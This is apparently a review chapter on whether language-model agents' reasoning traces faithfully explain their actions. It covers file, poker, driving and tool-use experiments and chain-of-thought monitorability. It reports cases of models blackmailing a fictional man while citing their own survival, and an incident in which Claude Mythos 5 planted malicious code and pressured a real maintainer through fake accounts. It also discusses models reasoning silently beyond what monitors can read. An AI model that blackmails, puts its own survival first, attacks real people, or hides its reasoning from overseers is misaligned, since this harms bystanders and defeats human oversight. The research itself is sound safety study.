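*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid world, which is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-20B saw a complete map of a maze and moved one square at a time toward a goal. The best probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. So some information about the move was present before the model reasoned,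 and reasoning added a good deal more.

For longer plans, by contrast, the probe was more accurate before reasoning than after. Before reasoning, it predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Reasoning also reduced the accuracy of a map of the maze reconstructed from the activations, from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from representing the overall layout and toward representing the next step.

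They also tried to change the agent's moves by copying in activations from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, at either the tokens describing the maze or the token just before the action. The model may not have used the information where the probe found it, or it may have had copies elsewhere.

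A probe's failure to find a decision is also weak evidence that none exists. After reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's next move was almost certain, but the probe still got a third of the moves wrong. The probe could have missed early decisions too, so 41.5% may understate how much was settled before the trace.

Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. Cox and colleagues could predict GPT-OSS-20B's answers about anachronisms with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering hardly changed those answers. They suggest this is because reasoning models rely more on their written text, but steering did change the tool calls of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because they thought its design, which sends each token through only part of the network, required a different technique.

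### Which decisions are settled early

A model is most likely to settle on an action before writing its reasoning when the prompt makes the choice easy, such as recalling a familiar term or recognizing that no available tool fits a request. In many of these cases, the model has at least a strong default before it writes, and its trace may read like an open inquiry even though little is in doubt. Models seem to work out logical deductions, hard science questions and moves through a maze at least partly in the text, which fits the argument that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through written tokens.

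When the action is settled depends on training as well as difficulty. Deciding whether to speak in a conversation doesn't take a long calculation, but the base Qwen3-8B could not do it sensibly without a reasoning trace, and its decision was hard to detect until the trace was almost over. After fine-tuning on the decision alone, the same model settled it before producing any tokens.

None of these experiments shows directly that a policy in reasoning mode had settled its action before writing its reasoning. A stricter test would change the activations only at the end of the prompt and then make the model write its original trace word for word. If the action still changed, those activations would have affected it without going through the written reasoning. If the action changed only when the model could write a new trace, they would have affected it through the reasoning.

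## Does the action follow what the reasoning says?

A model can lean toward one action before it writes anything and still choose another because of its reasoning trace. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, the model's answers about anachronisms were almost perfectly predictable before it wrote a trace, yet a misleading trace changed more than half of them. Researchers measure how much an action depends on a trace by altering the trace while keeping the prompt the same.

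When researchers alter a policy's reasoning trace to test whether its action follows the reasoning, the result depends on which part they alter. A driving policy might write "There is a tree in my lane", which states a fact, and then "I should move over", which is a conclusion about what to do. The car may follow the conclusion even if the policy did not base it on the tree.

### Ways of altering a trace

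Mouseli and Moayedi credit the basic tests of whether actions follow reasoning to Lanham and colleagues, who in 2023 cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler. Later researchers added swaps and resampling.

| Change to the trace | What a changed action suggests | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut it short | The missing part mattered | The model may act differently just because the trace is unfinished |
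| Insert a mistake | The action depends on that statement | The model may notice the mistake and correct it |
| Replace it with filler | The content mattered | Filler is unlike anything the model normally writes |
| Swap in a trace written for another situation | The action follows the trace over the prompt | Everything changes at once, so the test can't single out a sentence |
| Resample from one sentence onward | That sentence affects the outcome | The model may write the same idea again later |

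Disrupting the format can change an action by itself, as in Mendi and Bent's filler control, so researchers often combine several of these tests.

### Resampling a single step

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut a trace just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue from there many times. They compare the outcomes when the model writes that sentence with those when it writes something different. Because the prompt and the earlier text stay fixed, any consistent difference must come from the new text.

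They applied this to a scenario in which a model acting as an agent can blackmail a man called Kyle by threatening to expose his affair. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence.

Models often return to an idea after an experimenter deletes it. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, and called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them changed the outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. With two possible outcomes, that is roughly a change from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Removing a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair,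 had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues infer that the model's statements about survival are more like rationalizations than causes of its action. Their results are good evidence about the sentences but weaker evidence about the motive, because the prompt still contained everything that might have triggered self-preservation. The motive could have affected the action without appearing in the reasoning trace. Testing the motive's effect would require removing the threat to the model from the scenario.

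Crude edits can make a reasoning trace look less influential than it is. In the same study, researchers tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other second thoughts. Sentences written by hand, taken from another model or taken from the same model in a different context usually had almost no effect. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The handwritten sentences often seemed out of place, and the model ignored them or quickly overrode them.

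Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study traces that never mention a hint. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, had pushed a model toward a wrong answer. For each question, they took one trace that didn't mention the hint, removed the hint from the prompt, and had the model continue from the first few sentences of the trace. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. So the hint had worked at least partly through the text, as Zaman and Srivastava also found, by shifting many small choices about what to recall or recheck. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often with a hint.

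### Moving locked files

These tests mostly covered answers and a single dramatic decision. Mouseli and Moayedi tested a long series of ordinary actions. Their file agent has to archive unlocked files while a background program toggles the locks. The first message lists the state of each lock, and three toggles follow in each eight-turn episode. The history always determines the true state of the locks, so the researchers could check every command.

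The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In direct mode, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. In reasoning mode, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% in direct mode to between 3.4% and 4.8% in reasoning mode. The reasoning agents also archived more files, so they weren't just avoiding risk by doing less.

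To test whether the content of the trace was responsible, the researchers saved 400 prompts for each model and changed only the text between the prompt and the next command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: locked files targeted / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: locked files targeted / attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 / 43 | 21 / 52 |
| A row of dots as long as the model's own trace | 27 / 58 | 21 / 53 |
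| A trace from a different episode | 23 / 28 | 10 / 25 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 / 101 | 20 / 128 |
| The model's own trace | 3 / 52 | 2 / 46 |

The dots didn't help, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. A fluent trace about the wrong episode didn't make attempts safer either.

The correct table produced the most surprising result. Although it gave the models every fact they needed, they tried to move locked files far more often with it than with their own traces. The table also made Qwen3-8B more likely to act. It checked a file's lock 18 times, compared with 155 when it had no text before the command. The model's own trace seems to have provided something the table lacked, probably a decision about which file to handle next.

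### Swapping traces

The researchers then made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file was initially locked. The model wrote a trace for each prompt, and the researchers tried all four combinations of prompt and trace.

| Prompt | Trace written for | Qwen3-8B moves the file (of 114) | Qwen3.5-9B moves the file (of 104) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locked | Locked | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Unlocked | 43 | 41 |
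| Unlocked | Locked | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | 45 | 41 |

Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had its own trace. Given the trace written for the unlocked version instead, it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs, although the prompt still listed the file as locked. The same trace led to a move in only 45 pairs when the file was unlocked. In most of the others, the model did something else next. When only the prompt changed, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

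This is close to how policy A acts on the word in its trace in the earlier example of the agent at the door. The prompt still had some direct influence. In the locked version, swapping the trace raised the log probability of the move by 15.7 for Qwen3-8B. Changing the prompt under a fixed trace raised it by 7.5 with one trace and 1.5 with the other. These smaller increases were rarely enough to change the most probable command.

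The prompts in this test did not mention the file's lock after the first message, and the researchers excluded prompts after which the original agent had acted on that file. The result is therefore strong for the cases tested, but the rate over a whole episode may be different.

### Traces that go out of date

A harder version of the test adds a toggle, so the model must work out the current lock state rather than read it from the first message. In direct mode, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the old state. Of 122 pairs, it moved the file in 17 when the current state was locked and in only 4 when it was unlocked. With its own trace, it moved the file in 4 when locked and 37 when unlocked. With the traces swapped, the counts were 39 and 4, so its action again followed the trace.

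Qwen3.5-9B behaved differently. Its own trace cut moves of the newly locked file from 98 to 7 in 303 pairs, but moves of the newly unlocked file barely changed, from 13 without a trace to 12 with one. Swapping traces also changed little, more likely because the two traces in each pair recommended much the same action than because the model ignored its traces after a toggle. When asked about a lock after an odd number of toggles, Qwen3.5-9B answered barely better than chance, with or without reasoning. If neither trace had worked out the lock's state correctly, swapping them couldn't redirect the action.

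Old reasoning can also mislead an agent if it stays in the prompt. The researchers selected 75 cases in which the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced a toggle that locked it. In direct mode, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when the prompt contained its old notes and in 10 when it didn't.

Fresh reasoning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in one. In all 21, the program had toggled the same file earlier, and the model wrongly concluded in its new trace that the file was unlocked. In several traces, it even wrote that the program had toggled the file "again". In a rerun, numbering the announcements cut these errors from 26 to 13. The model acted on its mistaken reasoning, so the trace would have helped an engineer find the errors.

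Old notes were still useful when they remained correct. They reduced errors in direct mode, and keeping the full earlier reasoning in sixteen-turn episodes lowered Qwen3-8B's error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also reasoned at every turn.

### Facts and conclusions within the trace

A swap replaces both the stated facts and the plan. To separate their effects, Mouseli and Moayedi took each model's finished trace and reversed only the explicit statements about one file's lock, such as changing "alpha.log is locked" to "alpha.log is unlocked". Across all the pairs, there was only one case in which this edit changed whether the model moved the file.

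One edited trace from Qwen3.5-9B shows why. It listed alpha.log as unlocked, but the next part still contained the instruction not to touch the file and the conclusion that only report.txt was unlocked. The agent followed this unedited plan and left alpha.log alone.

In the locked version, the edit raised the probability of moving the file. For Qwen3-8B, the increase was about 28% as large as the one from the full swap, measured on a logarithmic scale. The edit also missed some statements, such as sentences about several files at once. But the action clearly depended more on the recommendation in the trace than on the facts given as reasons for it.

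The facts may still have mattered when the model formed its plan, because the researchers edited them after the plan was complete and left the plan unchanged. To test whether the plan depended on the facts, they would have to edit the facts before the model writes the plan and have it regenerate the rest of the trace.

### Does a correction count as ignoring the trace?

Khanzadeh (2026) tried that kind of edit in *Project Ariadne* and got a result that seems to contradict the swaps. An agent based on GPT-4o wrote a series of reasoning steps before answering each question. Khanzadeh replaced the first step with one that contradicted it, then let the agent write the remaining steps and answer again. Another language model judged how similar the two answers were.

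When the first step of the reasoning was false, the answers stayed nearly the same for 92% of general knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of math questions. In one case, that step denied that humans were causing climate change, but the final answer hardly changed. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was mostly theater and that the model's existing knowledge determined the answers.

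These numbers should be read with caution. The study describes 500 questions, but its overall rate of 77% comes from 30 traces. The category rates can't all come from those 30, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of at least 35.

The interpretation is also doubtful because Khanzadeh found that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. Suppose the file agent's trace correctly states that gamma is locked, and an experimenter changes this to "unlocked". The agent might continue, "Wait, two toggles leave it locked, so I won't move it," or simply, "So I won't move it," without comment. Both continuations lead to the same command and the same score. In the first, the trace includes an explicit correction, and the action follows from it. In the second, the conclusion contradicts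 the only reason given, so something outside the text must have produced it.

Correcting a false premise therefore shouldn't count as ignoring the reasoning, since we want people to do it too. But if the answer doesn't change, the original sentence wasn't necessary, because the model could reach the same conclusion from the prompt or from memory.

The difference between the two experiments is easier to see in symbols. Let s′ be the edited step, r the rest of the trace and a the action:

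P(a | o, s′) = Σ_r P(r | o, s′) · P(a | o, s′, r)

Mouseli and Moayedi's edit and Khanzadeh's edit both changed few actions, but for nearly opposite reasons. Mouseli and Moayedi held the reasoning r fixed, so their edit could affect only the last term, and the old plan, which was part of r, kept the action from changing. Khanzadeh let the agent write a new r, which gave it the chance to repair the argument.

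A better version of Khanzadeh's test would count open corrections separately and then look at the remaining runs. Macar and colleagues' method, which resamples until an idea stays out of the trace, partly does this. The much lower rate for mathematics also fits the argument from necessity, since a model can recall a fact about the climate more easily than the result of a calculation it has never seen.

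### Stated decisions in poker

The final step, from a stated decision to an action, looks more reliable. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played Texas Hold'em poker against one another. In some games, they had to write their decision on a separate line, such as "DECISION: call", before giving the action in JSON.

Wang compared two parsers for extracting the stated decision. One read the labeled line, and a cruder one searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match.

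| Model | Action contradicts the decision, by the crude parser | Action contradicts the decision, by the labeled line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 1.4% |

Most of the apparent contradictions came from the crude parser misreading the reasoning. The models considered several options before choosing one. A model might write "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and a parser that looks for phrases can easily pick up the rejected option. The parser also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's. Unlike the parsing failures described earlier, these errors don't affect the action.

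The low rates don't prove that the stated decision caused the action. A policy like policy B could select "call" before writing the labeled line, then write it both there and in the JSON. Changing the line to "raise" before the model wrote the JSON would test whether the line affects the action. Some driving policies are less consistent, stating one maneuver and carrying out another.

DeepSeek-Reasoner writes its reasoning trace in a separate field first and puts the labeled line in its answer, so its 1.4% measures agreement only within the answer.

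### From the reasoning to the decision

Wang then tested whether the model's stated decision followed from the numbers and the rule before it. The model had to estimate its equity (roughly its chance of winning the hand) and its pot odds (the amount needed to call divided by the size of the pot after the call). It also had to write out this rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

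In one hand, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. Pot odds of 0.167 could mean paying 10 chips to stay in for a pot that would then hold 60. A 42% chance of winning would return about 0.42 × 60 = 25 chips on average, so folding would have been a mistake. The rule required a raise, because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku instead wrote "DECISION: call", then explained that its hand was too marginal to raise against several opponents. It called, so the action matched the decision, but the decision didn't follow from the rule.

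The explanation came after the decision line, so it couldn't have influenced the decision. It may describe a consideration that did, or it may be a justification the model produced afterwards.

Wang compared each decision with one that a program computed by simulating the rest of the hand 500 times and applying a similar rule. The disagreements had several causes.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
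| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors that Wang could classify | 653 | 466 |
| Estimated equity was far off | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision broke the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close call near a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |
| Broken rules as a share of all readable decisions | 11.3% | 3.1% |

Haiku broke the rule in about one readable decision in nine. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely broke it, and its main problem was estimating equity. Its figures exclude the 38% of its responses that ended before it had written the required lines.

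When Haiku broke the rule, it erred on the cautious side 99.5% of the time, usually by calling or checking when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions. But raising is the most aggressive option, so any failure to raise when the rule requires it counts as cautious. If the rule required a raise in most hands, even random errors would mostly look cautious. That may well have been the case, because when a player can stay in for free, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning.

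Changing the prompt gives better evidence of hedging. Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not to comment on the quality of its hand. The share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. Haiku could therefore apply the rule in many of these cases, but without that instruction it acted on some other consideration.

Haiku copied the rule from the prompt. The rule is crude, and a good player might reasonably call in the example above, so Haiku's decision may have been sensible. But a reader who took the numbers and the rule as the reason for the call would still have been wrong, which is what matters for faithfulness.

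### Knowing and doing

Researchers call it the knowing-doing gap when a model produces or contains the right information but doesn't act on it. The evidence means different things depending on whether they look for that information in the model's output or inside the model.

Schmied and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 27B acts on the calculations in its trace. They asked it to play their button game using UCB, an algorithm that scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The model had to write out the algorithm, compute the scores and then choose a button. They measured knowing by comparing the scores in the trace with the correct ones, and doing by checking whether the model pressed the button with the highest score. A typical failure is greedy play, in which the model picks the best button it has already tried when an untried one has a higher score. As in the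 poker study, the trace can contain a correct calculation that the model doesn't act on.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, examined the models' activations instead. They first had four small models answer each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as unnecessary for a model on a given question if all ten of its answers were right, and as necessary otherwise. They then offered the models a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for factual questions.

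The models' choices disagreed with these labels in 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. Some models called the calculator unnecessarily, and others failed to call it when they needed it. As in Sun and colleagues' study, a probe could often predict from the activations whether a tool was necessary, and it was right in most of the cases where the model chose wrongly. Letting the probe decide whether Qwen3-8B called a tool reduced mismatches in arithmetic from about 42% to 9%.

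That improvement shows that useful information was present but, as with other probes, it doesn't show that the model used that information. The labels are also strict, since a model that answers correctly nine times out of ten is still labeled as needing a tool. And the models chose at the first token of their response, with no reasoning trace beforehand, so Cheng and colleagues found a gap between activations and actions rather than between reasoning and actions.

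The file agent showed a similar gap in direct mode. In 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 attempts to move or delete locked log files, the file's last stated value was "locked" and it had not been toggled since. When asked about such a file, the model almost always answered correctly. Reasoning before the command nearly eliminated these errors, so in this case writing the trace seems to have helped the model act on what it could already report.

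Asking an agent a separate question can also reveal knowledge that its trace doesn't contain. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had no part in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

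In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools. They started from the model's summary of its earlier work (long-running agents use such summaries in place of a full history) and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

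After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. Only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

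The attacks often didn't contradict the reasoning that accompanied them, because the question and the task were separate prompts and produced different reasoning. While attacking, Mythos 5 frequently wrote that the maintainer was simulated, so the attack was consistent with its reasoning in that run but not with its answer to the question. Its arguments were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

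Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They didn't edit the trace's claim that the maintainer was simulated, so they can't be certain whether it caused the attack or merely excused it. But the attack rate stayed the same however much evidence they added that the maintainer was real, so the claim was more likely an excuse. Testing only whether the action matched the trace would have missed the problem, because the false claim that nobody real was involved made the attack look consistent with the reasoning.

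## What training does to faithfulness

A third view in the dispute is that faithfulness depends on how developers build and train a particular policy. The other two sides tend to treat it as something language models either have or lack. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes the reasoning trace as an intermediate representation, much like the activations in a network's middle layers. Training shapes both in whatever way helps the model produce a high-scoring output. Ordinary reward doesn't require the trace to be a complete account of the computation, though it can look like one because it consists of words.

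On this view, a trace tends to contain the information that helps the policy earn reward, which may not be what a reader wants to know. An agent rewarded for getting through a locked door benefits from writing that the door is locked. If it also observed a sign marked "private", it gains nothing by mentioning the sign, although an investigator would want to know about it.

### Pretraining and silent reasoning

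OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how several stages of development affect a model's ability to reason without a trace and its controllability, which is how well it follows instructions about what its trace should contain. These abilities show how capable a model is of writing an unfaithful trace and still succeeding at its task, but neither measures faithfulness itself.

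Pretraining affects how well a model can reason without a trace. Progress in pretraining is usually measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this correlation. Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, so the process that makes models more capable in general also weakens the argument that they need their traces.

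Some changes to a model's architecture also improve silent reasoning. draganover cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Each extra pass adds serial computation that nobody can read. If the report is right, the looping must be fairly limited, since OpenAI's chief scientist has said Astra's serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

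UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the same trend from tests of models before their release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the results, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps, while the limit for earlier models AISI tested was about 6 minutes. At the yearly doubling that Ward and colleagues estimated, a rise from 6 to 40 minutes would take nearly three years. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they anticipated.

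This doesn't show that the traces Astra does write are false. But few single tool calls need as much thought as a problem that takes a good student 40 minutes. If silent reasoning about actions is anywhere near as strong as silent reasoning about mathematics, the argument from necessity applies mainly to long plans.

### Reinforcement learning and shorter traces

The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. OpenAI's November study found that it can increase controllability, as can training on model-generated text. But in an earlier OpenAI study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, a small open model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten when it learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. The researchers also gave 13 reasoning models instructions such as writing the trace only in lowercase letters. The leading models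 complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and models often wrote in the trace that they were failing to comply, then continued to fail.

The two findings may both be right. A model rewarded only for correct mathematics has no incentive to keep following style instructions, while training on a wider mix of tasks might make it follow them more reliably. Outcome reward has also had mixed effects on disclosure. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it made Claude mention hints more often at first, but further training brought no more improvement.

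Penalizing the content of traces can make them less informative, and OpenAI aims to avoid grading traces during reinforcement learning.

Developers also train models to write shorter traces, because every token costs money. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes training GPT-OSS-120B this way on science questions, with long responses penalized only when all of the model's attempts at a question were correct. On test questions, the average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24. Another language model rated how legible each trace was and how much of the reasoning behind the answer it covered. The average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is a small loss for removing two thirds of the text, although an average can hide traces that lost an important passage.

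### Five checks on a driving policy

Foutter and colleagues studied what reward does to the reasoning of a self-driving car, and they began with a causal definition of faithfulness. Their policy's trace has three stages. It describes the scene (z₁), justifies a move (z₂) and names a maneuver (z₃), such as yielding while staying in the lane. The policy then outputs a path as a series of points (a). In a fully faithful policy, each stage depends only on the one before it:

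P(a, z | o) = P(z₁ | o) · P(z₂ | z₁) · P(z₃ | z₂) · P(a | z₃)

The camera images, o, appear only in the first factor, so they can affect the path only through the text. If an experimenter overwrites any stage, the later stages and the path must change to match.

Testing this directly requires intervening on the trace, which Foutter and colleagues consider impractical as a training objective. They therefore derived five checks that a judge can apply to an ordinary log. The example failures below use the fallen tree.

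| What the judge compares | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- |
| Camera images and description | The description includes a tree, but the road is clear |
| Description and justification | The description is of a clear road, but the justification is a tree |
| Justification and maneuver | The justification is a tree in the lane, but the maneuver is to continue as before |
| Maneuver and path | The maneuver is a lane change, but the path stays in the lane |
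| Justification and path | The justification is a need to slow down, but the path speeds up |

A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five.

Foutter and colleagues prove that, if the judge is perfect, passing every check is necessary for faithfulness. A policy that meets the causal definition always passes because each stage gets all its information from the stage before, so the judge can always trace the later stage back to the earlier one.

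Passing isn't sufficient, because a policy could compute its path directly from the images and also write a consistent account of it.

The proof of necessity also assumes that each stage follows sensibly from the last. Suppose the policy mistakes the tree for a shadow, writes "shadow", and drives on because of that word. The text determines the path, but the trace still fails the comparison with the images. The checks therefore measure a mixture of faithfulness and sound reasoning. Engineers want both, but a failed check doesn't by itself show that the trace is unfaithful.

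### Better paths without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues first tested whether ordinary reward improves a policy's reasoning along with its driving. They compared a driving model from the Alpamayo family, trained by imitation, with a version then trained further by reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the recorded one, sideways and along the road.

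Reinforcement learning improved the path's sideways position most reliably in scenes where it also improved the reasoning trace. But the path also improved in scenes where the traces from before and after training were about equally good and neither fitted the scene, and even in some where the annotator preferred the earlier trace. When the two traces were much alike, the path's position along the road improved by similar amounts whether or not they fitted the scene.

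Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right. With only two hundred scenes, each group is small once the scenes are sorted by how their traces compare. A trace such as "slow down for the truck" also fits many paths. Training could therefore make the car brake more like a human driver without changing the trace, and the trace might still be causing the car to brake.

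### Adding a critic to the reward

To train for consistency, Foutter and colleagues built a critic, Pinocchio, from a small model that takes images and text. For each of the five checks, it estimates the probability c that the trace passes. The policy's reward adds the logarithms of these probabilities to a score for the path:

r = −(trajectory error) + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅ + (format reward)

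Trajectory error is the average distance between the points on the policy's path and those on the expert's. Because the critic's probabilities are summed as logarithms, one clear failure lowers the total sharply. If the critic gives each of the five checks a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.53. If one of those probabilities drops to 0.1, the total is −2.72.

The critic learned from labels that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned to a mix of sensible and deliberately inconsistent traces. On 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the check. The critic's balanced accuracy was 87% when measured against additional Gemini labels.

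The researchers trained several copies of one policy with GRPO, each with a different reward, on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. They tested the copies on about 20,000 scenes from Germany and used Gemini to judge the traces.

| Training | Trajectory error | Passes all five checks | Description fits images | Path fits maneuver | Path fits justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
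| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory reward | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Trajectory reward and critic | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |
| Reward for reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Reward for traces that predict the answer | 5.55 | 25.0% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Reward based on swapping traces | 4.20 | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |

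Trajectory reward raised full consistency from 27.7% to 43.4% without rewarding the reasoning. Most of the gain was in how well the path fitted the text, while the descriptions improved much less. Training may have increased agreement simply by changing the path. For example, if the trace recommends slowing for a cyclist and training makes the path slow down, the two will agree more often, whether or not one causes the other.

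Adding the critic raised consistency by another 18 percentage points, to 61.4%, and increased trajectory error by about 4%. But rewarding the policy for reasoning like an expert achieved 57.5% consistency, so the critic accounts for only a small part of the consistency that rewarding the reasoning can produce. The two methods were even closer on held-out scenes from the United States, at 64.8% and 62.4%.

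The bigger problem is that Gemini both supplied the critic's training labels and judged the final results. The policy was therefore trained to satisfy a small model that imitates its eventual judge. If Gemini tends to accept vague but agreeable justifications, the critic will have learned to accept them too, and training will have made them more common. The human annotators' checks don't rule this out, because they covered traces from the labeled dataset and not those of the finished policy.

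### Painted hazards

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the policies responded to a hazard added to the scene. They had Gemini edit 66 of the German scenes to include one, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane or a falling cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the trace responded properly to the hazard, whether the path did, and whether the policy both recognized the hazard and correctly linked its maneuver to it.

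In one scene with an added cyclist, the policy trained only on trajectory reward wrote that it should slow down, but its path sped up. Alpamayo's trace included a plan to yield, but its path steered without braking. The policy trained with the critic wrote that it would brake and did so.

Across all the scenes, the critic's policy met the full standard 7.6% of the time and Alpamayo 4.6%. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. They treat the test only as a directional signal, partly because none of the policies had trained on AI-generated images.

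Scored separately, the path of the critic's policy responded properly to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, or about 21. The trace also recognized the hazard and connected it to the maneuver in only about 5 of those. So in roughly 16 scenes, the car seems to have reacted to a hazard that its trace missed or didn't give as the reason. The camera images could apparently affect the path without going through the text, even after training for consistency.

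### Why a proxy can improve alone

A proxy is a score that a program can compute and that stands in for what the developers want. Here the developers want the text to explain the path, and the proxy is agreement between the images, text and path. A policy can increase agreement by changing its path to fit the text, which gives the text more influence on the path. Changing the text to fit the path also increases agreement, but it doesn't give the text more influence.

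The agent at the door shows how the proxy can improve without faithfulness improving. Suppose a red light on the door makes policy B fetch the key with probability 0.95, whatever it writes. At first it writes "locked" half the time and "open" the other half. A critic accepts a trace if the agent writes "locked" and fetches the key, or writes "open" and leaves it. Training then teaches the policy to write "locked" at every red light.

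| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes "locked" | 50% | 100% |
| Fetches the key | 95% | 95% |
| Word and action agree | 50% | 95% |
| Fetches the key after an experimenter writes "open" | 95% | 95% |

Agreement almost doubles, but the word has no more effect on the action than before. The trace still doesn't explain the action, though it now predicts it better, which may help someone watching the agent.

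When another part of the reward already fixes the action, a policy can often raise its score more easily by changing its stated justification than by changing what it does. In the driving study, the reward penalizes deviation from the expert's trajectory, so a policy would lose reward by changing its path to fit a poor justification, but not by changing the justification to fit the path.

Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward based on counterfactual swaps of the reasoning, which is closer to their causal definition. Consistency was 43.9%, barely above the 43.4% for trajectory reward alone. Perhaps the path still didn't depend on the trace, or perhaps it did and the five checks didn't detect it. Overwriting the maneuver in each trained policy's trace and seeing whether its path changes would show which, but their main results don't include this test.

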